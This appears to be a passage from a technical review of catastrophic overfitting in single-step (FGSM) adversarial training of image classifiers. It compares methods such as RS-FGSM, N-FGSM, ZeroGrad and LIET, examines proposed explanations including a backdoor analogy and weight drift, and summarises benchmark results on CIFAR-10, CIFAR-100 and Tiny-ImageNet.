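Results with early stopping don't show whether the shorter step prevents the collapse or only produces a better network before it. FGSM training with a step of 7/255 is the same as ordinary FGSM training at ε = 7/255, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM works without early stopping only up to ε = 6/255. Perturbation length can't be the only factor, because RS-FGSM worked up to ε = 9/255, where its perturbations are as long as a plain step of 8/255. If only length mattered, it would have stopped working at ε = 6.75/255, where its perturbations are as long as FGSM's at 6/255.

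Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found a similar gap in runs of 200 epochs. Plain FGSM stayed robust with steps up to 5/255 but ended with 0.11% robust accuracy at 6/255. RS-FGSM stayed robust with a step of 8/255, even though by the lemma its perturbations are as long as a plain step of 6.5/255.

They also tested the effect of length directly with Magnified-RS-FGSM, which stretches each image's RS-FGSM perturbation to the length of its FGSM perturbation. The stretched perturbation can leave the ball. The table shows robust accuracy at the end of training and at the best checkpoint. Its second column gives the average distance a coordinate moves in the gradient's direction after stretching, assuming a constant gradient.

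| RS-FGSM step before stretching | Movement along the gradient | ε = 8/255, final | ε = 8/255, best | ε = 12/255, final | ε = 12/255, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25ε | 0.39ε | 34.23% | 34.05% | 19.19% | 19.15% |
| 0.5ε | 0.66ε | 36.36% | 40.94% | 18.96% | 25.02% |
| 0.75ε | 0.83ε | 36.40% | 43.80% | 0.04% | 30.11% |
| ε | 0.92ε | 10.09% | 45.35% | 0.00% | 29.69% |
| Plain FGSM | ε | 0.00% | 40.46% | 0.00% | 25.09% |

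All perturbations at a given ε have the same length, so length cannot explain why only some runs collapsed. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli concluded that direction matters too. A perturbation that stays closer to its random start can be longer without causing a collapse, but it gives less robustness. At ε = 8/255, the best checkpoint's robustness rises from 34% to 44% as the step grows from 0.25ε to 0.75ε.

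The noise seems to allow a longer gradient step than training could otherwise tolerate. With a step of 0.75ε at ε = 8/255, the stretched perturbation moves an average of 6.6/255 along the gradient, and training did not fail. A plain step of 6/255 was already too long. This difference doesn't fit an explanation based only on movement along the gradient.

### Removing the clipping

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli then ran RS-FGSM without clipping the result back to the ball. At ε = 8/255 with a step of ε, robust accuracy at the best checkpoint rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.35% to 82.66%. The largest ε at which training did not collapse rose from 8/255 to 11/255.

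The perturbation is 1.15 times as long as FGSM's without clipping and 0.82 times as long with clipping. The longer perturbation was safer, contrary to the length explanation.

For a constant gradient, removing the clipping lowers the cosine between the perturbation and the sign vector from 0.92 to 0.87, although they removed it to follow the gradient's sign as closely as possible. It also raises the average distance moved along the gradient from 0.75ε to ε. The network therefore trains against a stronger attack, which could explain the higher robust accuracy but doesn't explain why the collapse comes later.

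### Noise as data augmentation

N-FGSM uses more noise and no clipping. For each image x, de Jorge and colleagues draw noise η uniformly between −k and +k in each coordinate and train on

x + η + α · sign(∇x L(x + η)),

with k = 2ε and α = ε by default. The unclipped method of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli is the case k = ε. The mean squared length is d(k²/3 + α²), so the default perturbation is about 1.53 times as long as FGSM's and 1.7 times as long as that of RS-FGSM. It nevertheless avoided collapse at every ε up to 16/255 in the main CIFAR-10 experiments.

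De Jorge and colleagues also varied the noise and the step separately at ε = 8/255. These are their average robust accuracies over three runs:

| Noise in each coordinate | Step 0.75ε | Step ε | Step 1.25ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ±0.5ε | 44.14% | 47.93% | 0.00% |
| Up to ±ε | 44.44% | 48.16% | 49.68% |
| Up to ±2ε | 44.44% | 48.12% | 49.77% |

A random start helps because its noise can keep training from collapsing. The step size determines how robust the network becomes, and when training did not collapse, changing the noise shifted robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Without noise, training collapsed at every step size of ε or more. Longer steps need more noise, and noise up to ±ε was not enough to prevent a collapse with a step of 1.5ε.

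The middle column is particularly hard to explain by length. Noise of ±0.5ε, or four brightness levels, makes the perturbation about 4% longer than FGSM's, yet robust accuracy is 47.93% instead of zero. The exact distribution of the noise matters little. Normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation gave results within about 0.2 points, even though it has no upper limit.

Noise alone does not produce robustness at this ε. De Jorge and colleagues found that training on noise without a gradient step helped only against very small perturbations. Training with a larger perturbation does not help every method either. When they trained RS-FGSM at ε = 12/255 and tested it at 8/255, robust accuracy was zero.

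They also found that clipping reduced robust accuracy, and that the reduction was larger with more noise. With noise up to ±2ε, clipping would shorten a gradient step of ε to 0.5ε on average, compared with 0.75ε for noise up to ±ε.

Their explanation for the benefit of noise is that it keeps the loss close to linear. A second-order approximation shows how this could work. If the noise has variance σ² in each coordinate, then

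E[L(x + η)] ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) · (sum of the second derivatives of L).

Lowering the average loss over noisy images therefore also lowers this measure of curvature, and σ² grows with the square of the noise range. The nearly linear loss around N-FGSM networks fits this explanation, but networks that have not collapsed tend to have a nearly linear loss anyway, so the noise may not be the cause.

The default noise was not always enough. For a wider network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, de Jorge and colleagues had to double it from ±2ε to ±4ε. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they had to shorten the step for the same network at ε = 10/255 and 12/255.

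### The two uses of the random start

In RS-FGSM, the random start affects both the point where the attack computes the gradient and the point from which it steps. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli removed the randomness from each in turn and report that training failed both times, though they give no figures.

Training fails if the attack computes the gradient at the original image but still steps from the random start, even though the perturbation has the same expected length as in RS-FGSM. Training also collapses if the gradient comes from an independent random point, which leaves the expected length unchanged too. Both results count against the explanation that a random start helps by changing the perturbation's expected length.

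If the attack computes the gradient at a random point but steps from the original image, every coordinate moves by the full step. With a step of ε, the perturbation is as long as FGSM's, so either the extra length or the missing noise could explain a collapse. Either could also explain the collapse of RS-FGSM with a step of 2ε, where the random start also affects only the gradient.

These failures fit the view that the noisy image is a separate training image, so FGSM must compute the gradient at that image and step from it. The experiments don't explain why computing the gradient at one point and stepping from another is so damaging, since before the collapse these mismatched attacks raised the loss about as much as RS-FGSM did.

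A random start seems to matter less when the attack takes several steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion left it out of their PGD training because it brought no improvement.

### Leaving out unreliable coordinates

FGSM moves a coordinate with a tiny gradient as far as one with a large gradient. A slight change in the network's weights can reverse the sign of the tiny gradient and move that coordinate from one limit to the other. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, blame such coordinates for the collapse. Their method, also called ZeroGrad, changes RS-FGSM as follows:

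1. Compute the gradient at a uniformly random start.
2. Set the smallest entries to zero, usually 35% of them on CIFAR-10.
3. Take a step of 2ε along the signs of the remaining entries and clip to the ball.

In ZeroGrad, about 65% of the coordinates end at ±ε and the rest keep their random starting values, so the method still depends on a random start. At ε = 8/255, ZeroGrad reached 47.55% robust accuracy with a step of 2ε, whereas RS-FGSM collapses with that step and reached 45.10% with a step of 1.25ε.

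ZeroGrad leaves out small gradients, which weakens the attack only slightly. If the gradient entries followed a normal distribution, the smallest 35% would account for only 10% of the rise in loss that the linear approximation predicts. RS-FGSM with a step of 1.25ε loses 14% of that rise, because it shortens the movement in coordinates with large and small gradients alike. ZeroGrad's perturbation is 0.88 times as long as FGSM's, and RS-FGSM's is 0.89 times as long, so ZeroGrad's attack is slightly stronger at almost the same length.

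Golgooni and colleagues argue that their methods do more than shorten the perturbation, because no step size made RS-FGSM as robust. That comparison concerns final accuracy, so it doesn't establish what prevents the collapse. Their results on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, fit well with the explanation that shorter perturbations prevent it. RS-FGSM collapsed when its perturbations were 0.89 times as long as FGSM's, but not when they were 0.82 times as long. ZeroGrad, which left out the 45% of entries with the smallest gradients, did not collapse at 0.84 times. Leaving out a random 45% would show whether it matters that the omitted gradients are small.

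Their second method, MultiGrad, is better evidence that unreliable signs matter. It computes gradients at several random points, usually three, and keeps only the coordinates where the gradient has the same sign at every point. It moves those coordinates by ε from the original image and leaves the others unchanged, so no random noise remains in the perturbation. With one random point, MultiGrad would be the version of RS-FGSM that uses the random start only to compute the gradient, which Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli report as failing. MultiGrad reached 48.18% with two points and 47.85% with three.

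Removing coordinates also shortens the perturbation, so MultiGrad does not rule out the length explanation. Judging by the average size of its perturbations, MultiGrad left about a tenth of the coordinates unchanged early in training and about a quarter at the end. De Jorge and colleagues found that some MultiGrad runs still collapsed at a larger ε of 14/255.

### Changing the step from image to image

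*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* reports early collapses on images with large gradients, which suggests that the longest safe step may differ between images. One way to adapt the step is to search for the nearest misclassified point, as Kim and colleagues do.

De Jorge and colleagues found that checking twice as many points along the RS-FGSM direction did not prevent collapse at large ε. They then replaced the search with a random choice, multiplying each RS-FGSM perturbation by a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This avoided collapse at every ε they tested and gave higher robust accuracy than Kim and colleagues' method on three datasets. Picking the right point for each image is therefore not essential. The random factor halves the average perturbation length, which supports the length explanation, but it also adds randomness, so the result does not show whether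 the shorter length or the added randomness is responsible.

A single step of DeepFool also adapts its length to each image. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that training with it avoided collapse at ε = 6/255 but not at 8/255. Adding a random start prevented collapse up to 16/255 but somewhat reduced robustness, so the random start helped even with an adaptive step length.

### Changing the norm

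Mehouachi and Jabari start at the original image and add no noise. Their l^p-FGSM replaces the cube with a rounder set, the perturbations whose l^p norm is at most ε. For a gradient g, the best perturbation under the linear approximation is

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · ( |gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q )^(q−1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

As p approaches infinity, q approaches 1 and the step becomes FGSM. At p = 2, the step follows the gradient itself. For values of p between these, coordinates with small gradients move less than those with large ones. If one gradient entry is a hundredth the size of another, its coordinate moves 22% as far as the other's at p = 4 and 74% as far at p = 16.

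They first observed that l-infinity training collapsed at ε = 8/255 while l2 training at ε = 32/255 did not. However, that l2 limit allows a perturbation of length at most 0.125, whereas a perturbation to a corner of the l-infinity cube has length 1.74, about fourteen times as much. De Jorge and colleagues did find collapse in l2 training, at much larger limits than researchers usually test.

Lowering p at a fixed ε also shortens the perturbation, to at most d^(−1/p) times FGSM's length. In 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, training worked up to a value of p between 16 and 32. At p = 16 and p = 32, the maximum lengths equal those of plain FGSM steps of 4.8/255 and 6.2/255, respectively, which are close to where plain FGSM begins to fail. The networks and schedules differ, but the fixed-p results are what we would expect from the length explanation.

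Mehouachi and Jabari offer a different explanation, that collapse occurs when a few coordinates dominate the gradient. They measure this with a participation ratio, adapted from quantum mechanics:

PR₁ = ( ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ )².

PR₁ equals d, the number of gradient entries, when all entries have the same size, and 1 when only one is nonzero. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector is √(PR₁/d). If 100 of 3,072 entries were equally large and the rest negligible, PR₁ would be about 100 and the angle about 80 degrees, so FGSM would move in a very different direction from the gradient.

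The method chooses p separately for each image. It also uses an entropy gap, ΔH, which measures how unequal the entries are. With ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁, the gap is the plain average of −log ρᵢ minus its average weighted by ρᵢ, and it is zero when all entries have the same size. The rule is

q = 1 + ( τ·√(d/PR₁) − 1 ) / ΔH, with τ = cos((1 − β)θ).

The setting β controls how far the perturbation turns from the sign vector towards the gradient. On CIFAR-10, β is 0.01, which corresponds to a 1% reduction in the angle between the perturbation and the gradient. If the gradient entries are normally distributed, PR₁ is 64% of d and ΔH is log 2, so p is about 140. The perturbation is then only about 5% shorter than FGSM's, the same length as a plain FGSM step of 7.6/255.

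Mehouachi and Jabari saw no collapse in 200 epochs at ε = 8/255 or 16/255. If p stayed near 140 for most images, a shorter step alone could hardly explain this, because plain FGSM fails over that many epochs even with a step of 6/255. Whatever the reason, a random start is not the only way to prevent collapse. Their comparisons with other methods need some caution, because they report 0.00% accuracy for RS-FGSM under PGD-50 at 8/255 but 35.77% under AutoAttack, which is normally the stronger test. The two figures probably come from different training runs.

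They also suggest how noise might help. They prove that adding uniform noise to a gradient is likely to raise PR₁ if the noise is larger than enough of the small entries, while noise smaller than every entry slightly lowers the expected PR₁. The proof concerns noise added to the gradient itself, but a random start adds noise to the image, and they point out that the network may not turn that into independent noise in the gradient.

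PR₁ drops sharply when the collapse begins, as the concentration explanation predicts. But the input gradient changes in many other ways then, and Mehouachi and Jabari call the pattern preliminary. The drop could be a cause of the collapse or one of its effects.

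## What makes a network lose its robustness so suddenly?

FGSM produces corners both before and after the collapse, so the change must be in the network. Researchers have looked for it in single filters, image features, the perturbations and the path the weights follow during training.

### A single filter

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect. It has one convolutional layer with four filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image), followed by ReLU units and a weighted sum. They trained it with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10/255. Gradient alignment and accuracy under PGD fell together, as they do in a ResNet-18.

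After the collapse, one of the four filters resembled a Laplace filter, a standard edge detector. A simple Laplace filter multiplies a pixel's value by 4 and subtracts the values of its four neighbours. Its output is zero where the image is smooth, but if a perturbation raises the pixel by ε and lowers each neighbour by ε, the output changes by 8ε. For the rest of training, the learned filter kept its shape, but its weights and the weights on its output grew much larger than those of the other three filters.

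Only units that are on contribute to the input gradient, so for a network with one filter and output weights of equal size, the cosine between the gradients at an image and at a noisy copy is

(share of units on in both) / √(share on in the image × share on in the copy).

On unaltered images, most of the edge filter's units were off, but a little random noise switched on nearly half of them. If the noise raises the share of units that are on from 2% to 50%, the cosine is at most 0.02/√(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.2.

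Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment of the whole network from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. This one filter therefore caused most of the nonlinearity. The experiment doesn't explain why the filter grew, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters with the same effect in deep networks.

### Causing the collapse by changing the images

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues caused the collapse deliberately by adding a pattern to each training image that reveals its class:

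x̃ = x + β · v(y).

Here v(y) is a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s for class y, and β is its strength. The patterns vary slowly across the image, so they overlap with the content of ordinary photographs.

At ε = 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training on the original CIFAR-10 images did not collapse. With the patterns added, the outcome depended on β. When β was much smaller than ε, the network did not use the patterns and was about as robust as without them. When β was much larger, the patterns alone were enough for high robustness. When β was close to ε, robust accuracy fell to zero.

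In the last case, the pattern is useful but not sufficient. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, an attack can weaken the pattern from eight brightness levels to two but cannot reverse it. The remaining pattern can be too faint to stand out, so a robust classifier has to use both the pattern and the rest of the image.

This result bears on coverage because FGSM training used corners of the same ball with and without the patterns, but it collapsed only with them. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also induced the collapse on four other datasets, in a larger network and with l2 perturbations.

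To find out what the networks had learned, they tested the networks on images with the right pattern, no pattern or another class's pattern. An ordinarily trained network used only the patterns. It was nearly perfect with the right pattern, no better than chance without one and almost always wrong with another class's pattern. A PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the image. The FGSM-trained network also used both until about epoch 8, when it lost its robustness and began to behave like the ordinarily trained one.

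They also tracked the curvature of the loss, measured as the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. Curvature rose steeply before epoch 8 with both FGSM and PGD. It then levelled off with PGD but kept rising with FGSM, ending 100 times as high. In another control, they removed the part of each image that overlapped with the patterns before adding the pattern, so a linear classifier could identify the pattern without interference from the image. FGSM training did not collapse at any combination of β and ε they tried, and curvature stayed low with both attacks.

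They infer a sequence of events from these results. To become robust, the network combines an easy feature with harder ones, which makes the loss more curved. Eventually the curvature makes FGSM ineffective. Training then no longer rewards the harder features, and the network relies on the easy one again. A separate classifier trained on the network's internal features supports the last step, because its accuracy on the original images rose until the collapse and then declined.

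The evidence for this in ordinary photographs is less direct. On unmodified CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, curvature also rises with both attacks and then explodes only with FGSM. Removing high-frequency detail from the images raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% that PGD training reached on the same images. This is consistent with a role for the edge-detecting filter, which responds to fine detail. But removing the detail did not help at ε = 16/255, so high-frequency detail cannot be the only kind of feature involved.

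### Label information in the perturbation

Collapsed networks often classify FGSM examples more accurately than unaltered images, an effect called label leaking. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a network can predict the label from the perturbation. They gave each image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation for that label and checked whether the network predicted that random label.

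This perturbation should make the random label less likely, so a network that has not collapsed should predict that label for fewer than 10% of images. After a collapse at ε = 16/255, the network predicted it for more than 90%. The perturbation now encoded the label used to compute it. At ε = 8/255, the share reached only about 40%.

He and colleagues traced much of this effect to one channel, the output of a single first-layer filter. In a ResNet-18 that had collapsed at ε = 8/255, they removed the one channel out of 64 whose output varied most across the training images. Accuracy on FGSM examples fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while accuracy on unaltered images changed by only 0.4 points. The filters behind such channels had widely varying weights, which He and colleagues take as a sign that the filters respond to high-frequency detail. A deep network can therefore have something like the Laplace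 filter, at least for recognising FGSM examples. Removing the channel did not by itself restore robustness to PGD. The network regained it after a little more training, but later collapsed again.

The code seems to be more a result of the collapse than its cause, because the share of images with a successful random label rose gradually as training continued after the collapse. The code's growth could also explain why FGSM perturbations at a fifth of their length eventually do more damage than full ones. In one of He and colleagues' examples, short steps fooled the network, but it recognised the label when the steps were near full length.

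Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, found that some of these codes transfer between images, so a perturbation computed on one image can make the network more likely to give another image the same label. Their method, LIET, is meant to remove this label information during training. It computes a perturbation for each class on a plain grey image, randomly adds it to or subtracts it from the training images of that class, and then runs the attack. It also softens the labels and penalizes the network for giving different predictions on unaltered and perturbed images.

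Transfer from the grey image was often strong at ε = 16/255 but close to chance at 8/255. LIET also works well at 8/255, where transfer was weak, so its success there is weak evidence that transferable codes cause the collapse. The penalty on differing predictions could be enough to keep the loss from curving sharply.

### The comparison with backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network by adding a trigger, such as a small patch, to some of the training images. The network then predicts the attacker's chosen class whenever the trigger appears. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a collapsed network has learned a similar rule, with part of the FGSM perturbation as the trigger. They see an even closer parallel in "unlearnable" data, where small perturbations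 on every image lead a network to learn the perturbations instead of the images' content.

Zhao and colleagues ran their main tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255. They kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and penalised perturbations that resembled their class's average. RS-FGSM training then ended with 14.76% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.00% without the penalty. They conclude that class-specific triggers exist. The penalty's success is weak evidence for this, since GradAlign, which does not target class-specific patterns, also prevented the collapse at this ε in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs. Zhao and colleagues' plots also show that the perturbations of different classes overlap after the collapse, so any trigger can be only a small part of the perturbation.

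Methods for removing backdoors also helped. One epoch of training on unaltered images ended the collapse, although it tended to return. Penalising outlier weights, those far from the average size in their layer, had a more lasting effect. Training stayed stable in all three runs and ended with 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. A standard penalty on the size of all weights did not prevent the collapse, which suggests that a few extreme weights matter more than large weights in general. The oversized filter in the four-filter network fits this result.

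The outlier penalty also worked on unlearnable data, as expected from the comparison, but only when the perturbations were small. It raised accuracy from 10.05% to 86.48% for perturbations of 6/255 and from 9.85% to 46.57% for 8/255.

A backdoor's trigger comes from an attacker, whereas FGSM computes a new perturbation from the current weights at each update. The backdoor comparison describes the collapsed network reasonably well, but it doesn't explain how a network without a trigger begins to produce and detect one.

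### Drifting weights

Pan studied how the weights move during the collapse. In FGSM training at ε = 8/255, Pan saved the current weights, w, every 100 batches, along with a running average, w̄. Each batch updates the average as follows:

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w.

The averaged weights reflect roughly the last 2,000 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, the accuracy of the current weights under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while their accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout.

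Pan then tested networks along the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones,

w(a) = w̄ + a · (w − w̄), with a between 0 and 1,

and ran the training attack again at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every path. On the paths measured after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. The training loss can stay level because FGSM gets worse at finding harmful perturbations as the network becomes less robust.

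Label smoothing may make the loss look flatter than it is. Pan's training assigns part of each label to the wrong classes, with a smoothing value of 0.4. If this part is spread evenly over all ten classes, the lowest possible loss is 1.44, and guessing gives a loss of 2.30. At a loss of 1.8, a change of 7.5% would cover about a sixth of that range. Even so, the loss changes much less than robust accuracy does.

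When the loss hardly changes along a direction, its gradient barely pushes the weights either way. Pan argues that random differences between batches can then carry the weights out of the robust region, with nothing to bring them back.

The network also loses its robustness on some images earlier than on others. Pan followed 1,000 validation images and found that 16% of those initially robust lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be images that the network had classified correctly by only a small margin. A second network lost its robustness in a similar order. The 2024 paper *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* links the attack's loss of effectiveness to images that the network misclassifies even before the attack. Both results suggest that the failure starts with images that are difficult for the network.

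### Resetting the weights to their average

The averaged weights can stay robust for longer, so Pan uses them to recover when robustness drops. After each epoch, the method measures accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images. If this accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the method replaces the current weights with the average and continues training. It allows at most five resets, at least three epochs apart.

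Pan combined the resets with a single-step method whose loss has three main terms:

CE(z, y) + m · ‖z − z′‖² + (γ/B) · ‖Z − Z′‖\*.

Here z and z′ are the network's outputs for an unaltered image and its perturbed version, and CE is the classification loss. Z and Z′ contain the outputs for a batch of B images, and ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The weights m and γ increase during training. The classification term uses only unaltered images, while the other two terms keep the outputs for perturbed images close to those for unaltered ones.

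The table compares accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The results for the other methods come from Pan and Yao's benchmark.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |

Pan's method takes about half as long as PGD training. Its attack starts each coordinate at ±0.5ε, takes a step of ε and clips the result, so each coordinate ends at ±0.5ε or ±ε. The method matches PGD training without using perturbation values between −0.5ε and 0.5ε, except for pixels at the ends of the brightness scale.

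We can learn little about the resets from most of these scores. No resets occurred in the reported CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet runs, and they occurred in only one of four CIFAR-10 runs. Without the reset rule, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, ending at about 7.5%. One of those seeds finished normally with the rule, even though no reset occurred. Pan notes that adding measurements to training can change which runs collapse.

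The main comparison therefore provides direct evidence from one rescued run, but further tests of that run are convincing. It ended at 50.61% with a threshold of 8 points and at 7.94% with a threshold of 10, where the reset came an epoch later and the average had already deteriorated. A reset at a fixed epoch, without detection, gave 49.99%. Resetting can clearly work, but four runs without a collapse are too few to show that it always does. Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could be as high as 53%.

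For plain FGSM, resetting gave 38.34%, barely above the benchmark's 37.28%. Pan attributes this to the weights drifting steadily in one direction. The average eventually drifts too, so each reset returns training to a less robust point. Without the limit of five, the method reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs.

This failure weakens the idea that random drift causes the collapse, because Pan measured the flat paths in plain FGSM training. A steady drift needs a steady push, even a weak one. The easy features that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe could provide it, which would fit the rise in accuracy on unaltered images.

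Random drift would also eventually move the average. If each batch adds an independent random step, the average follows the weights with a delay. Among the benchmark runs that collapsed, the averaged weights collapsed later in four of eleven on CIFAR-10 and in all nine on CIFAR-100 for which Pan could recover the data.

### Is coverage a cause or a condition?

These accounts can fit together as a feedback loop. Learning to combine features makes the loss more curved, which weakens FGSM. Training then uses weaker examples, which do less to keep the network robust, so the curvature can grow further. The network may also learn to predict labels from the perturbations, which makes FGSM examples even easier to classify. Such a loop would explain how a gradual loss of agreement between FGSM and PGD over 200 to 300 batches can end in a collapse that takes about 75 batches. However, no experiment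 has tested the whole sequence.

Accounts differ on how much of the network is responsible. The edge filter, the first-layer channel and the weight outliers suggest that it is a small part, but Pan found the change spread across many layers. Resetting the most-changed parts to their earlier values raised validation accuracy under PGD-10 from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. A single channel may be enough to recognise FGSM examples even if the loss of robustness involves much more of the network.

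Zhao and colleagues come closest to naming narrow coverage as the cause. They conclude that FGSM's single step restricts the directions of its perturbations and so leads to the collapse. Their measurements don't support this well, because FGSM perturbations within a class were less similar to one another than PGD perturbations were. The network's predictions, however, were more uniform with FGSM.

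Results from He and colleagues are also evidence against the idea that the collapse is simply due to a shortage of varied examples. At ε = 16/255, training collapsed even when the single step started from a point found by a seven-step PGD attack. PGD training also collapsed when the step size was 12/255 or larger, and adding more steps did not prevent it.

Coverage matters more when it means finding high-loss points. If an attack keeps finding them, the training loss rises as the network becomes less robust, whereas FGSM can stop finding them without any noticeable rise in the loss. This weakness makes the collapse possible but does not determine whether it happens. At ε = 6/255, FGSM has the same weakness on the original CIFAR-10 images, where training can succeed, and on the images with added patterns, where it fails.

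The balance of causes may be different for other kinds of perturbation. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*, studied attacks that may change only a limited number of pixels. They attribute the collapse to the single-step attack choosing those pixels poorly and so failing to find the high-loss points.

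## How robust are classifiers trained with single-step examples?

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the best single-step methods produce networks that resist AutoAttack almost as well as PGD-trained networks. Plain FGSM is 13 points behind, and RS-FGSM is 7 points behind. The gap to PGD also depends on the dataset and widens as ε grows.

### A controlled comparison

Published scores are hard to compare because researchers use different networks and training schedules, and some add extra images. Pan and Yao designed the FastAT Benchmark to remove these differences. They rewrote 21 methods in one codebase and trained each three times without extra data, for 100 epochs per run, with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and label smoothing. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images and tested it with AutoAttack.

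These are some of their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 33 |
| Kim and colleagues | 84.80% | 38.33 ± 1.55% | 35 |
| RS-FGSM | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 94 |
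| FGSM-PGI (prior-guided start) | 79.72% | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 44 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 43 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 49 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 |

NuAT is 0.39 percentage points behind PGD with weight averaging, or about 39 of the 10,000 test images, and takes less than half the time. N-FGSM is 2.7 points behind and takes no longer than plain FGSM.

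Networks trained with any of these methods still lose accuracy on unaltered images and misclassify many images under attack. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, a similar network with ordinary training classified 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and none under PGD. The most robust networks in the benchmark classify 80% to 82% of unaltered images correctly and misclassify about half of all images under attack.

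Pan is also an author of LIET and of several other methods in the benchmark, so the ranking is not fully independent. But the code and settings are public, and NuAT, which other researchers developed, ranks above LIET on CIFAR-10.

### Which PGD result is the fair comparison?

The two PGD rows, with and without averaged weights, differ by 6.2 points. Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging to every method, yet they list PGD both ways without explaining why. Plain PGD is most likely the one exception. Pan's later analysis of the benchmark's records supports this, because it follows averaged weights in the single-step runs.

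The fair comparison for N-FGSM is therefore averaged PGD. N-FGSM scores 3.4 points higher than plain PGD, but only the N-FGSM network was averaged in that comparison. Averaging raises PGD's score by more than the gap between N-FGSM and the best method in the table.

### How the scores hide collapses

Plain FGSM scores 37.28% even though it normally collapses at this ε. Keeping the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy selects a network from before the collapse. Pan found that averaged weights often stay robust after the current weights fail, so weight averaging can also hide a collapse.

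The FGSM network's low benchmark accuracy on unaltered images, 69.17%, is consistent with a checkpoint saved early, before training collapsed. When Wong and colleagues stopped plain FGSM training before its collapse, their network had a similar accuracy of 71.14% on unaltered images and 38.86% under PGD. Without early stopping, the accuracies were 85.18% and 0.00%. The benchmark score thus shows how robust a network can become through FGSM training before the training fails, provided that someone tests the network regularly with a multi-step attack.

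Selecting a network by its PGD-10 accuracy can also yield one that has already failed. ELLE, another single-step method, averaged 50.74% accuracy under PGD-10 but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points under AutoAttack. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would give this average and spread. The failed run must still have done well under PGD-10, since ELLE's standard deviation there was only 3.46 points.

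Kim and colleagues' method has a milder version of the same problem. Its accuracy falls from 51.46% under PGD-50 to 38.33% under AutoAttack, a loss of 13 points, whereas averaged PGD training loses less than 4. Kim and colleagues' method scores well above RS-FGSM under PGD but almost 5 points below it under AutoAttack.

### Results on harder datasets

The benchmark also includes CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with larger images than CIFAR's. Pan and Yao report these accuracies under AutoAttack, again at ε = 8/255:

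| Training method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Hours on Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.62% | 14.87% | 2.3 |
| Kim and colleagues | 18.83% | 11.94% | 2.6 |
| RS-FGSM | 21.42% | 16.33% | 2.3 |
| ELLE | 21.21% | 18.81% | 5.4 |
| N-FGSM | 24.86% | 18.79% | 2.3 |
| GradAlign | 25.37% | 17.87% | 10.0 |
| FGSM-PGI | 26.29% | 19.55% | 3.1 |
| LIET | 26.64% | 19.88% | 3.2 |
| NuAT | 14.41% | 10.20% | 4.3 |
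| PGD | 21.44% | 17.04% | 7.9 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 26.90% | 19.77% | 7.9 |

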